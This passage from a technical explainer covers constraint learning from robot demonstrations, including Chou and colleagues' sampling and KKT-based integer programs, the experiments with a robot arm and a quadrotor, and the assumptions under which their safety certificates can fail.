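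### Hit-and-run sampling

Even the three-step task has infinitely many cheaper trajectories, so the learner works with a sample of them. Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, a general method for drawing random points from a set that is hard to describe directly. Here, each "point" is a whole trajectory. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start at the demonstration.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of trajectories.
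3. Find the stretch of that line on which trajectories cost less than the demonstration and meet the known constraints.
4. Jump to a random point on the stretch, record that trajectory, and repeat from there.

In the example, a trajectory consists of the four coordinates of its two waypoints. Suppose the random direction lowers both waypoints by the same amount β. The cost becomes 3 + 2(1 − β)², which is below 5 when β is between 0 and 2. If the sampler draws β = 0.7, the waypoints are at (1, 0.3) and (2, 0.3), and at least one of these is unsafe. After enough jumps, the samples spread evenly over the set of cheaper trajectories.

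The ends of the stretch are easy to find here because the cost is quadratic. The same calculation works for any robot with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, and a numerical root finder handles other convex costs. With nonlinear dynamics, the line may cross the set in several pieces. The sampler then tries a random step along the line and, after each miss, shrinks the range of steps towards its current position until a step lands inside the set. The samples still converge to a uniform distribution, but more slowly.

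Sampling takes longest when the dynamics leave the robot little freedom. The set of cheaper trajectories can then be so thin that every jump between samples is tiny, which Chou and colleagues list as a limitation in their journal article. In the 2018 experiments, sampling 300,000 trajectories took 11.5 minutes for a point robot that could step in any direction, while sampling 10,000 took two hours for a simulated car with a limited turning rate.

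The 2018 method needed the equations of motion in closed form, but the 2019 version by Chou and colleagues works with a simulator instead. The sampler draws sequences of controls, and the simulator computes where each one leads. The learner then checks whether the resulting trajectory reaches the goal, respects the known limits and has a lower cost than the demonstration. The simulator must be accurate, because a trajectory that the real robot cannot follow gives no evidence about the unsafe set.

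By the monotonicity lemma, leaving out a trajectory can only enlarge F, so the certificates remain valid even when the sample is incomplete. This allows heavy pruning. In one 2019 experiment, the researchers drew 250,000 cheaper trajectories for each stretch of a demonstration and passed 500 of them to the solver.

### The grid version

The 2018 method divides the constraint space into cells and gives each cell i a binary variable Oᵢ, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The conditions are short:

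- for every demonstration, the variables of the cells it crosses add up to 0;
- for every cheaper trajectory, the variables of the cells it crosses add up to at least 1.

The learner then runs the cell-by-cell test on every cell that no demonstration crossed. Suppose a cheaper trajectory crosses cells 3, 8 and 9, and demonstrations have crossed 3 and 9. Setting O₈ = 0 then makes the problem infeasible, so cell 8 is unsafe.

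On a grid, a cell can be certified as unsafe only if some cheaper trajectory crosses it and otherwise stays in cells that demonstrations visited. If every cheaper trajectory through the cell also crosses another unvisited cell, the solver can mark those other cells as unsafe and this one as safe without violating any condition. The learner therefore depends heavily on short detours and on demonstrations that pass close to the cell.

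Because the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, the 2018 experiments used only one- and two-dimensional grids. One experiment used 1,600 cells to cover a square 4 units across that contained a U-shaped region. In another, a mobile robot on hilly ground had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The grid covered steepness rather than the map, so about 30 cells were enough, and Chou and colleagues recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration.

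Assuming a shape for the region reduces the data needed as well as the number of variables. In their journal article, Chou and colleagues repeated the U-shape experiment, assuming that the region consists of three boxes. They recovered the region exactly with six of the original eleven demonstrations, and the solver needed 125 cheaper trajectories instead of 300,000.

### The program for a polytope

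The 2019 method replaces the cells with a parameterization. Its basic case is a polytope, a convex region with flat faces, such as a box or a pyramid. For a polytope with N faces, a state k lies inside when

Hⱼ(θ)k < hⱼ(θ) for every face j from 1 to N.

Hⱼ(θ) sets the direction of face j and hⱼ(θ) sets its position. Both are affine in θ, so for a recorded state k, the inequality is linear in the unknowns.

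Suppose the unsafe set is the polytope. Every demonstrated state k must lie outside it, which means on the far side of at least one face. The program expresses this with N binary variables b₁, …, b_N for each such state:

- Hⱼ(θ)k ≥ hⱼ(θ) − M(1 − bⱼ) for every face j;
- b₁ + … + b_N ≥ 1.

If bⱼ is 1, the state lies on or beyond face j. Every cheaper trajectory, on the other hand, must have at least one state inside the polytope. If its states are k₁, …, k_T, the program gives it T binary variables z₁, …, z_T:

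- Hⱼ(θ)kᵢ < hⱼ(θ) + M(1 − zᵢ) for every face j and every state i;
- z₁ + … + z_T ≥ 1.

If zᵢ is 1, the state kᵢ lies inside all the faces, so it is unsafe. As in the earlier big-M example, an inequality has no effect when its variable is 0.

For this program, M is large enough if, for every face j and every allowed θ, it exceeds hⱼ(θ) − Hⱼ(θ)k for every demonstrated state k and Hⱼ(θ)k − hⱼ(θ) for every state k on a cheaper trajectory. (Chou and colleagues' 2019 theorem uses the second expression in both places, but their proof relies on the pair given here.) No finite M would work if θ could be arbitrarily large, so the researchers restrict each parameter to a range in advance. In the arm experiment, they allowed position limits between −1.5 and 1.5 and angle limits between −π and π. The proof of the certificates holds only if the true limits also lie in these ranges.

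When the safe set is the polytope, as with the tilt of the bartender's glass, demonstrated states satisfy all the face inequalities and need no binary variables. A state on a cheaper trajectory may violate any of these inequalities, so it needs one binary variable per face. A six-dimensional box has 12 faces, so a cheaper trajectory with four states between its start and goal adds 48 binary variables.

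### The 2019 experiments

Chou and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, each with a box-shaped constraint they had set themselves, so they could check the results against it.

| Robot | Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | Sampling time | Time to find a θ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with seven joints | Position and orientation of the hand (6 dimensions) | 7 | 12.5 minutes in total | about 2 seconds |
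| Quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state | Angular velocity (3 dimensions) | 2 | 8.5 minutes in total | 12 seconds |
| Arm pushing a block | Position of the block (2 dimensions) | 2 | 2 hours per demonstration | about 1 second |

The arm's seven demonstrations came from an optimizer that minimized the same cost as in the bartender example. The hand had to stay within position limits and could tilt by at most 1.5 degrees in two of its three angles (the journal article gives 3 degrees), while the third angle was free. The shortest motion in joint angles swings the hand along an arc that leaves the permitted region. The demonstrations therefore reach the limits, and many lower-cost trajectories cross them. With all seven demonstrations, the certified safe set matched the true one in the published plots, and the certified unsafe set filled the true unsafe set except for a small gap in one of the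 tilt angles.

The quadrotor had to fly around a region given to the learner in advance while keeping its rate of rotation about each axis between −0.006 and 0.006 radians per second. Each limit could initially be anywhere between −π/2 and π/2, a range about 260 times as wide as the correct one. The learner recovered both the safe and the unsafe set exactly from two demonstrations.

In the pushing experiment, the centre of the block had to stay out of a rectangle. The motion of a pushed block has no convenient formula, so all the cheaper trajectories came from a simulator, which explains the long sampling time. The arm also can't place the block freely at a chosen point on its path, so the learner had no short detours, only 1,000 long trajectories per demonstration, each with an unsafe state somewhere along it. These trajectories, together with the assumption that the unsafe set is a single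 rectangle, were enough to recover most of the safe and unsafe sets without certifying any state wrongly. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because the researchers made the two demonstrations by hand and describe them as not exactly optimal.

These numbers of demonstrations are small partly because the researchers picked demonstrations that would be informative about the constraint. When they instead chose random starts and goals for 35 tasks with a U-shaped region in the plane, coverage grew more slowly because many paths never came near the region, but accuracy hardly changed.

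### Accuracy, coverage and the neural network

Chou and colleagues define accuracy for the safe set as the fraction of the certified safe set, by volume, that is truly safe, and they define accuracy for the unsafe set equivalently. They measure coverage by intersection over union, but for the arm's unsafe sets they computed it on the complements, the regions outside those sets. The arm's safe box fills only about four millionths of the space the learner considered. If the learner failed to certify an unsafe region a thousand times as large as that box, intersection over union would still be above 99 percent on the unsafe sets themselves, but about 0.1 percent on the complements.

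The researchers trained the comparison neural network with ten random seeds, which set its initial weights, and reported the average and range. They scored it only on certified states, which is reasonable because an undecided state is safe under some constraints that fit the data and unsafe under others. A score there would partly measure luck and would penalize the network for answering where the other method abstains.

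The method's score is the fraction of its "safe" labels that are correct, while the network's is the fraction of truly safe states that it labels safe. The difference doesn't matter when every certificate is correct, because the method then scores 100 percent by either definition on the states it has certified.

The network was less accurate on all three robots. It did worse on the quadrotor than on the arm, which the researchers attribute to the quadrotor's dynamics allowing fewer cheaper trajectories. They say that in the pushing experiment, it failed to capture that a long unsafe trajectory may contain just one unsafe state.

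However, the integer program assumed, correctly, that the constraint was a box, and the network did not. Many of the certified labels follow from the data only under that assumption, so the comparison measures the benefit of assuming the right shape as well as that of checking every consistent constraint. A two-dimensional experiment in the same paper supports this reading. The unsafe region was a diagonal "I", which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly, and the network was about as accurate as the integer program.

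The method's main practical drawback is the computation that the cheaper trajectories require. Sampling them took far longer than finding a θ that fits, and the number of binary variables grows linearly with the number of trajectories, both demonstrated and sampled. In the worst case, the time to solve an integer program grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, so pruning the sample is often necessary even though it discards evidence. In 2019, Chou and colleagues named learning without extensive sampling as a direction for future work. In their 2020 bartender experiment, they used conditions that an optimal demonstration satisfies, so they did not need to generate alternatives.

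## Evidence from the local optimality of a demonstration

A trajectory is locally optimal if no nearby trajectory that meets all the constraints has a lower objective value. People can achieve local optimality much more easily than global optimality. Someone guiding the bartender's arm past the left side of the customer can keep smoothing the motion until no small change would shorten it, without finding out whether passing on the right would be shorter. Every globally optimal trajectory is also locally optimal, so assuming only local optimality still allows every globally optimal demonstration.

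In 2020, Chou and colleagues showed how to define F from local optimality alone. When the cost and constraints are differentiable, a local optimum normally satisfies the KKT conditions. These conditions involve only the demonstration and the gradients of the cost and constraints along it. The learner can therefore write them down from the recording without sampling lower-cost trajectories.

### What each KKT condition reveals

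The KKT conditions assign each constraint a number, its multiplier, which measures how strongly the constraint holds the trajectory back from a lower cost. Let λₜ be the multiplier of the unknown constraint at time step t, when the demonstration is at the constraint state kₜ. A value of θ belongs to F if, for every demonstration, some choice of multipliers meets four conditions:

- feasibility: g(kₜ,θ) ≤ 0 for every t;
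- nonnegative multipliers: λₜ ≥ 0 for every t;
- complementary slackness: λₜ g(kₜ,θ) = 0 for every t;
- stationarity: ∇c(ξ) + Σₜ λₜ∇g(kₜ,θ) + similar terms for the known constraints = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each number in the trajectory changes.

Feasibility means that every demonstrated state is safe, which the learner already assumed. The feasibility conditions for the known constraints contain no unknowns, so the learner can drop them.

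Stationarity means that if a small change to the trajectory would lower the cost, some constraint must block that change. The known constraints may be enough to block it. For example, a car may swing wide only because its turning circle is large, in which case the recording gives no evidence of an obstacle. If the known constraints are not enough, the unknown constraint must help block the change, and its gradient shows which way the boundary faces.

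A negative multiplier would mean the unknown constraint keeps the trajectory inside the unsafe set. Ruling this out lets the learner identify which side of the boundary is unsafe.

By complementary slackness, the multiplier λₜ can be nonzero only if g(kₜ,θ) = 0, meaning that kₜ lies on the boundary. If stationarity cannot hold with λₜ = 0, the boundary must pass through kₜ. This gives the learner an equation for θ, whereas feasibility gives only an inequality.

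### A path that bends at a box

The three-step task from the previous section shows how the conditions work together. Only the landing points must be safe. The robot moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0) through (1, 1) and (2, 1), and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. Every step is shorter than the limit of 2. Assume the unsafe set is a box with x between a₁ and b₁ and y between a₂ and b₂.

At the waypoint (1, 1), the gradient of the cost is 2(1, 1) − 2(1, 0) = (0, 2), so lowering the waypoint would reduce the cost at a rate of 2. The unknown constraint must therefore contribute (0, −2). The sides of the box cannot contribute this because their gradients are horizontal. The bottom has gradient (0, 1) and would need a multiplier of −2, which would violate the second condition. The top has gradient (0, −1), so its multiplier is 2. By complementary slackness, the top of the box is then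 at the height of the waypoint, so b₂ = 1. The calculation for (2, 1) is the same, and the top must reach both waypoints, so a₁ ≤ 1 and b₁ ≥ 2.

Every box in F now has its top at height 1, so every state at or above that height is certified safe. No state is certified unsafe yet, because the box could be a sliver just below the waypoints. The straight path underneath the sliver would be shorter, but it isn't close to the demonstration, so local optimality does not rule out the sliver. The argument from global optimality did rule it out, and proved two discs below the waypoints unsafe.

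A second demonstration that passes below the box, through (1, −1) and (2, −1), puts the bottom of the box at a₂ = −1. Every state with x between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 1 is then certified unsafe.

Suppose the true box runs from 0.5 to 2.5 in x and from −1 to 1 in y. The robot could land at (0.5, 0), jump over the box to (2.5, 0) and finish at a cost of 4.5, compared with 5 for each demonstration. The demonstrations are therefore only locally optimal. The certificates from the KKT conditions are still correct because they require only local optimality, but a learner that assumed global optimality would wrongly infer that (0.5, 0) or (2.5, 0) is unsafe.

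### The integer program for unions of boxes

Chou and colleagues wrote these conditions as a MILP for unsafe sets made of several polytopes. Each face has a known direction, and only its position depends on θ, as in a box with sides parallel to the axes. A state k is inside a polytope when a·k < b(θ) for every face, where the vector a is the face's direction. Enough polytopes can approximate any shape, but the MILP becomes slow to solve when there are many.

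As before, the program uses big-M conditions to require that each demonstrated state lie on or beyond at least one face of every polytope. It also requires complementary slackness at one or more faces of each polytope. A binary variable q marks the faces where the program enforces it, and two more binary variables, z₁ and z₂, encode the condition:

- λ ≤ M z₁;
- a·k − b(θ) ≤ M z₂;
- z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 − q.

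If q is 1, then z₁ or z₂ must be 0. Either the multiplier is zero or the state is not beyond the face. A state that is on or beyond a face, but not beyond it, lies exactly on it. (The printed program does not require the state to meet both conditions at the same face. This lets in some extra values of θ, which enlarges F and so cannot make a certificate false.)

Stationarity counts only the marked faces, so it contains the product of q and the face's contribution L, which is λ times a known gradient. A linear program cannot contain a product of two unknowns, but it can represent this one exactly because q is either 0 or 1. The program replaces the product with a new variable R. If L is known to lie between a lower bound l, which is at most 0, and an upper bound u, which is at least 0, two conditions suffice:

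- l q ≤ R ≤ u q;
- L − u(1 − q) ≤ R ≤ L − l(1 − q).

When q is 0, the first condition forces R to be 0 and the second has no effect. When q is 1, the second condition forces R to equal L. For the waypoint (1, 1), the vertical part of L is −2. With bounds of −10 and 10, R is −2 if the program marks the top face and 0 otherwise.

Bounds of −1 and 1 would exclude the correct value of −2, and with it the true θ. The caution about M in the earlier programs therefore also applies to the multipliers. Chou and colleagues omit the exact conditions for brevity and note only that the constants must be large enough.

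This program uses four binary variables per face for each recorded state, or 16 per state for a box in the plane. The total grows with the number and length of the demonstrations, but the program uses no sampled trajectories that would add to it.

Human demonstrations rarely satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, so Chou and colleagues strictly enforce only feasibility and nonnegative multipliers, and minimize the total violation of stationarity and complementary slackness. They offer no guarantee that the safe and unsafe sets given by the fitted θ are inner approximations, because nobody knows in general how a demonstration's excess cost relates to its violation of the KKT conditions. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) uses the same exact and approximate versions of the conditions to learn the regions that a multi-stage task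 refers to.

### When θ also tilts the boundary

The exact program works because θ moves each face without turning it. If θ also changes the direction of the boundary, the gradient of g depends on θ, and the stationarity condition multiplies that gradient by the unknown λ. Because θ and λ are both continuous, the method used for q no longer works.

Suppose, for illustration, that the unsafe set is the region under a curve, with

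g = θ₁ + θ₂x − x²/4 − y.

At any recorded state, this function is affine in θ (linear plus a constant). Its gradient with respect to the state is (θ₂ − x/2, −1), so the stationarity condition contains the product λθ₂. A demonstration goes from (−3, 0) to (3, 0) in two steps through (0, 1), with the same cost as before. At the waypoint, the gradient of the cost is (0, 4). Stationarity requires λ(θ₂, −1) = (0, −4), so λ = 4 and θ₂ = 0. The waypoint must also lie on the curve, so θ₁ = 1, and the exact conditions recover θ completely.

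The relaxation by Chou and colleagues replaces the product of λ and the gradient with a free vector ℓ. A binary variable sets ℓ to zero wherever the multiplier is zero, so the relaxation is exact at states away from the boundary. At the waypoint, ℓ can equal (0, −4) whatever θ₂ is. The relaxed constraints still force the curve to pass through (0, 1), but not to be level there. The start and goal must be safe, which limits θ₂ to the range from −5/12 to 5/12.

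A solver might return the wrong value θ₂ = 0.3, under which the demonstration would not be locally optimal. The soundness proof still holds because it requires only that F contain the true value, 0. The state (1, 0.2) is unsafe and (1, 2) is safe for every θ₂ in the range, so both certificates are correct. The exact conditions certify (1, 0.5) as unsafe, but the relaxation leaves it undecided. By the monotonicity lemma, relaxing the conditions can lose certificates but never create false ones. Chou and colleagues used this relaxation for an elliptical region around glassware that an arm had to avoid.

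The exact program can handle a complicated boundary without a relaxation. In the fourth-degree example described earlier, g is a polynomial in x and y, minus θ. Because θ disappears on differentiation, the gradient at a recorded state is a known vector, such as (15, 15) at the origin, and the exact program applies. Any state with a nonzero multiplier lies on the boundary, where the polynomial equals θ, whose true value was 2 in that experiment. This explains how Chou and colleagues could recover the whole safe and unsafe sets from two demonstrations.

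### An unknown cost

Unlike the comparison with sampled trajectories, the KKT conditions can still be used when some parameters γ of the cost function are unknown, such as the weights on different kinds of movement. The cost appears only in the first term of stationarity, which becomes ∇c(ξ,γ). If the cost is affine in γ, this term is too, because ξ is known from the recorded trajectory. The program remains a MILP with a few more unknowns, since γ is not multiplied by θ or λ.

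In the box example, suppose the demonstrator weights the squared vertical part of each step by an unknown γ between 0.5 and 2. The gradient of the cost at (1, 1) becomes (0, 2γ), and the top of the box needs a multiplier of 2γ. The multiplier is positive for every allowed γ, so the top is still at height 1.

The feasibility test also searches over γ, so a certificate holds for every allowed cost that fits the demonstrations. The certificate is correct if the true γ is in the allowed range.

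But the range for γ must not be too wide. If γ could be 0, vertical movement might carry no penalty, and the learner could explain the bend without assuming an obstacle. Chou and colleagues kept the weights between 0.01 and 3 in their quadrotor experiment, where the correct weights were all 1.

### When multipliers do not exist

The proof that certificates are correct requires the true parameter θ* to satisfy the KKT conditions. Chou and colleagues justify this by stating that every locally optimal demonstration satisfies them, but in general this holds only under a regularity condition called a constraint qualification. The most common one requires the gradients of all constraints that hold with equality at the optimum to be linearly independent. Without a constraint qualification, an optimal trajectory may have no multipliers that satisfy the KKT conditions.

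This can lead to a false certificate. Suppose a robot must go from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps, each of length at most 1. Its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths plus the height y of the waypoint. The only feasible waypoint is (1, 0), so the trajectory through it is optimal for any unsafe box that does not contain that point.

A lower waypoint would reduce the cost, and only the step limits prevent it. But at (1, 0), the gradients of the two limits point in opposite horizontal directions, so no combination of them can balance the vertical part of the cost gradient. The KKT conditions can then hold only if the unknown constraint balances it, which puts the top of the box at height 0, directly under the waypoint. Every state above that height would be certified safe. If the true box lies directly above the waypoint, between heights 1 and 2, the state (1, 1.5) is wrongly certified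 safe.

The 2020 paper states no constraint qualification. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* likewise assumes in its problem statement that multipliers exist. Zhang and colleagues state regularity conditions for the learner's fitting problem, but not for the demonstrator's problem.

The gap does not arise when the dynamics and all the constraints are affine in the trajectory, because multipliers then exist at every local optimum without a further condition. A problem with a box-shaped obstacle, linear dynamics and a separate limit on each coordinate of a step belongs to this class. The robots in the 2020 experiments fall outside it because the bartender's steps have a limit on their squared length, the position of its hand is a nonlinear function of its joint angles, and the quadrotor has nonlinear dynamics.

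The example also depends on the robot having no slack. If the steps could be even slightly longer than 1, the waypoint could drop a little, and multipliers would exist. Failures of this kind are therefore probably rare, but a theorem meant to give certainty should state the condition. A learner can check part of the condition before solving anything, by testing whether the gradients of the known constraints that hold with equality are independent, which they are not in the example.

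A more cautious learner could use the Fritz John conditions, which hold at every local optimum without a constraint qualification. They give the gradient of the cost its own multiplier, which can be zero as long as some other multiplier is not. In the example, a zero multiplier on the cost and equal positive multipliers on the two step limits satisfy stationarity for any box, so the learner would infer nothing about the box from stationarity.

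### Unknown dynamics and constraints of unknown form

The stationarity condition contains the gradients of the dynamics, so the 2020 method needs the equations of motion in closed form, not just a simulator. It also requires a known parametric form for the constraint. The learner can start with one box and add more until the program has a solution, but this still requires knowing that boxes are the right building blocks. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) removes the need for a known parametric form by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state. The learner trains it on the boundary states and directions obtained from the KKT conditions, but the method still needs known dynamics.

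In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues addressed both limits. They first train a neural network on the expert's recorded motions to predict the next state from the current state and control. If the form of the constraint is known, they replace the equations of motion with this network and look for the θ that violates stationarity least.

They tested this on four simulated robots, each with one expert trajectory and one unknown number in the constraint. The method recovered a squared obstacle radius of 64 exactly and estimated another as 0.0484 when the true value was 0.04. For two robots that had to stay at or above a position of −3, it estimated the limits as −2.98 and −2.05. All three errors make the constraint too strict, but the method does not guarantee this. The researchers link the largest error to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less closely.

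If the form of the constraint is unknown, a method called Counterfactual KKT represents it with a second neural network. One part of the training penalizes violations of conditions modelled on KKT. This part treats each time step separately, because training on the conditions for whole trajectories was numerically unstable.

The other part reintroduces higher-reward trajectories. The learner takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, adds random changes to the controls, and uses the learned dynamics to predict the result, so the robot never has to carry out the changed controls. It keeps a changed stretch if its predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends, is higher than that of the expert's controls. Training then raises the constraint network's average value along these stretches, so that the network tends to classify their states as unsafe.

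Neither part worked well alone on five simulated walking and running tasks. With only the KKT part, the network accepted too many states on four of the tasks. With only the lower-cost stretches, it rejected every state in a benchmark dataset of mixed behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared the combination with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings that may contain violations. In four mazes, the combination's average intersection over union with the true unsafe region was 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE.

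On the five walking and running tasks, robots trained with the learned constraint broke the true constraint 35 to 97 percent less often than robots trained with ICSDICE. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 time steps. A two-legged robot still averaged 74.3 violations. The researchers learned the constraint from safe demonstrations alone, but they also used the mixed recordings to train the robots' final behaviour. The main method requires a known, differentiable reward.

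Zhang and colleagues prove that a stretch with a higher reward must contain an unsafe state, but only if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics and the estimate of future reward are exact. The 2020 method was designed to avoid assuming global optimality. The researchers describe their conditions as idealized. When they checked the selected stretches against the true constraint, 92 to 100 percent contained at least one unsafe state, depending on the task. A neural network can tolerate some mislabeled examples, but in a feasibility test, a single safe trajectory recorded as unsafe can exclude θ* from F.

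Their other theoretical result, for the version with a known form, bounds how far the recovered θ moves when the weights of the dynamics network change slightly. It does not show that the true θ belongs to any set the learner can compute. Neither version proves that any particular state belongs to the true safe or unsafe set.

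## Assumptions whose failure makes a certificate false

Every certificate depends on the true parameter θ* belonging to F. θ* can be missing because no θ describes the true constraint, because a recorded or inferred fact is false, or because the solver searched only part of F. Without θ*, a certificate for a state k is still correct if some other θ in F gives k its true label, but nothing guarantees that such a θ exists. The test doesn't detect that θ* is missing unless F happens to be empty.

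### An unsafe interval that no task revealed

Suppose the one-dimensional track has a second unsafe interval, from 0.5 to 0.7, besides the one from 3 to 7. The learner's six facts are still true: demonstrations visited 1, 2, 8 and 9, and states 4 and 6 are unsafe. A single interval still fits these facts, so a learner that assumes one interval certifies everything from 0 to 2 as safe, including the unsafe state 0.6. No analysis of the six facts could reveal the error, because a track with only one unsafe interval would produce the same facts.

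If the learner allows two intervals, the true pair fits the data and 0.6 becomes undecided. But then only the visited states 1, 2, 8 and 9 and the unsafe states 4 and 6 remain certified, as the earlier two-interval example showed.

In 2019, Chou and colleagues proved what happens in general when the true unsafe set is a union of N* simple sets, such as boxes, and the learner assumes N of them:

- if N = N*, the certified sets are inner approximations of the true safe and unsafe sets;
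- if N is larger than N*, they are still inner approximations;
- if N is smaller than N*, neither certified set has to lie inside the true one.

With too many sets, the learner can still describe the true constraint by leaving the surplus sets empty, so θ* is in F.

If the learner assumes too few sets, there may be no θ that describes the true constraint. In the paper's counterexample, the unsafe set needs two boxes but the learner assumes one. For example, suppose the unsafe set consists of two unit squares with lower left corners at (0, 0) and (3, 3). If the learner knows that (0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5) are unsafe, any single axis-aligned box that contains both points also contains (2, 2). The test therefore certifies (2, 2) as unsafe, although it is safe.

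### Adding sets until the data fit

When N*, the number of simple sets in the true constraint, is unknown, Chou and colleagues start with one set and add another whenever the program has no solution. The number they stop at, N, can't exceed N*, because the true constraint fits the data with N* sets. N may well be smaller than N*, since the demonstrations may never have come near some part of the constraint. On the track, the procedure stops at one interval and misses the one around 0.6.

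The third theorem is that every simple set in every θ that fits the data overlaps the true unsafe set. This holds if each unsafe path has only one state that no demonstration visited, but it can fail otherwise. For example, the learner might know only that demonstrations visited 8 and 9 and that a path through 5 and 9.5 is unsafe. One interval is enough to explain this, and it could be the interval from 9.2 to 9.8, which touches neither unsafe interval. The proof doesn't cover the case where a fitted set explains an unsafe path by containing a safe state on that path.

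Data alone can't provide an upper bound on N*, but knowledge of the workplace sometimes can. For example, an engineer may know that a room contains at most ten pieces of furniture and that each fits a box. Chou and colleagues point out that any such bound, however loose, makes the certificates correct, but that a loose bound may leave the certified sets small.

With a looser bound, the test can certify far less of the track. Suppose a new task shows that 0.6 is unsafe. One interval can't contain 0.6 and 4 without also containing the safe states 1 and 2, so there must be at least two intervals. If the bound is two, one interval must contain 0.6 and end by 1, and the other must contain both 4 and 6. The test then certifies everything from 4 to 6 as unsafe, and everything from 1 to 2 and from 8 onwards as safe. If the bound is three, the third interval could again lie almost anywhere, and the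 test certifies only the individual states for which there is direct evidence.

As demonstrations cover more of the space, N approaches N*, so the certificates become correct in the limit. But the learner cannot tell from the data when N has reached N*. Chou and colleagues used the smallest number of boxes that fit in all their 2019 experiments with unknown forms, so the guarantee for too many sets did not cover those experiments. In their 2020 quadrotor experiment, the procedure started with one box for the buildings, found no solution and added a second. There were two buildings, so the smallest number was also correct.

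### The U-shape and the diagonal "I"

The 2019 paper tested the growth procedure on a U-shaped unsafe region in the plane, which takes three boxes to describe, a number the learner wasn't given. The learner received six demonstrations from an optimizer, one at a time, along with sampled lower-cost trajectories. After the second demonstration, two boxes fit the data, but the learner certified some safe states as unsafe and accuracy fell. Two boxes could no longer fit the data after the third demonstration. Three boxes could represent the region exactly, so the false certificates disappeared, but coverage fell because F now contained many more candidates.

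Because of this fall in coverage, the earlier advice that a robot can store certificates and keep using them applies only while the form stays the same, so that new data can only shrink F. When the learner adds a box, some of the old certificates may be false, so it has to discard them all and test the states again.

In the experiment with the diagonal "I", Chou and colleagues needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes to fit one, two, three and four demonstrations. The certified sets covered the true ones far better than the grid method's did. But no θ describes the true region, so the theorems guarantee none of these certificates. The grid method had a smaller problem of the same kind. Its grid lines did not match the slanted edges, so some of its unsafe certificates were wrong, though its certified safe set had no errors.

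Every box in this experiment also had to be at least 1.25 units wide and high, and this minimum size is part of the assumed form. An isolated obstacle one unit across would violate it, so F would not contain the true constraint, even with enough boxes.

A certificate for one state k needs only some θ that labels k and all the recorded states correctly, even if that θ does not describe the true region exactly. If the learner allows enough boxes of any size, such a θ always exists, because it can put a tiny box around each truly unsafe state among these finitely many. For the same reason, such a learner certifies very little beyond the data.

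### Demonstrations that cost too much

Even when the assumed form is right, F can exclude θ* if a demonstration is not optimal. The learner records trajectories with a lower objective value than the demonstration as unsafe, but in that case some of them may be safe.

The learner can correct for this given a bound on how far the demonstration is from optimal. Suppose the demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any safe trajectory. Any trajectory whose cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ then has a lower cost than every safe trajectory, so it must violate the unknown constraint. Trajectories with costs between this threshold and the demonstration's cost may be safe, so the learner leaves them out.

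Allowing for suboptimal demonstrations can discard most of the evidence. In the three-step task from (0, 0) to (3, 0), the demonstration through (1, 1) and (2, 1) costs 5. If it is optimal, moving only the first waypoint proves that a disc of radius 0.5 is unsafe. If its cost may be up to 5 percent above the optimum, the radius falls to 0.36, and at 10 percent it falls to 0.15. If the learner accepts only trajectories that cost less than 0.9 times as much as the demonstration, the disc disappears.

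The learner must apply the threshold to the cost of the whole trajectory, even when the learner changes only a short stretch, because all the excess cost may lie in that stretch. The first two steps of the demonstration cost 3. Moving the first waypoint to (1, 0.6) lowers this to 2.52, which is less than 0.9 times 3. But the whole trajectory still costs 4.52, which is above the threshold of 4.5. The point (1, 0.6) may therefore be safe, and a learner that applied the factor of 0.9 to the stretch alone would wrongly record it as unsafe.

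Chou and colleagues tried the 0.9 threshold on five demonstrations by a person who used handheld controllers to drag a simulated seven-joint arm through a virtual-reality scene. They reduced each continuous motion to ten time steps. As in their experiment with optimal demonstrations, the hand had to stay within a six-dimensional box. One of the hand's three angles was free, but after the first few demonstrations the learner had certified some values of this angle as unsafe. The researchers attribute these false certificates partly to reducing the motions to time steps and partly to not knowing exactly how suboptimal the person was. In the fifth demonstration the angle came close to both ends of its range, which removed most of the error.

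The certified safe set had no such errors because of its assumed shape. When the safe set is a box, the smallest box around the demonstrated states is always certified safe. Any path that leaves a larger candidate box also leaves this one, so if any box fits the data, the smallest one does too, and the certified safe set is exactly that box. It lies inside the true safe box as long as the demonstrated states are safe, even if the learner has mislabeled trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations. When the unsafe set is the box instead, such mislabeling can make safe certificates false.

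### Discarding conflicting evidence

Mislabeled trajectories can also leave the program without a solution. Chou and colleagues handle this by giving each lower-cost trajectory a slack variable v that is 0 or 1. The program requires the trajectory to contain an unsafe state only if v is 1. The solver then looks for a θ that allows v to be 1 for as many of these trajectories as possible.

This gives a reasonable fit, but the largest consistent group of trajectories may be wrong. On the track with the original single unsafe interval, suppose the learner correctly records 4 and 6 as unsafe, but a careless demonstration leads it to record 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 as unsafe too. A single interval can't contain both groups, because the safe state 8 lies between them, so the solver drops the two true labels and keeps the three false ones. Every interval with the best score then lies between 8 and 9, and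 a test that accepts only these intervals wrongly certifies 5 as safe. The false labels outnumber the true ones only because the sampler happened to draw three trajectories from the same bad demonstration.

A cautious learner could instead keep every θ that contradicts at most m labels, where m is an upper bound on the number of false labels. With m = 3, the true interval stays in F and 5 becomes undecided. But someone has to supply m, as with δ.

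For another set of human demonstrations, Chou and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with probabilities. People steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. The learner treated any trajectory whose cost was less than 0.9 times the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability steadily to zero as the cost approached the demonstration's. A trajectory with 0.95 times the demonstration's cost counted as unsafe with probability one half. The resulting map had the largest error of all the grid experiments, and the researchers offer no guarantee for maps computed this way.

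### Violations between recorded instants

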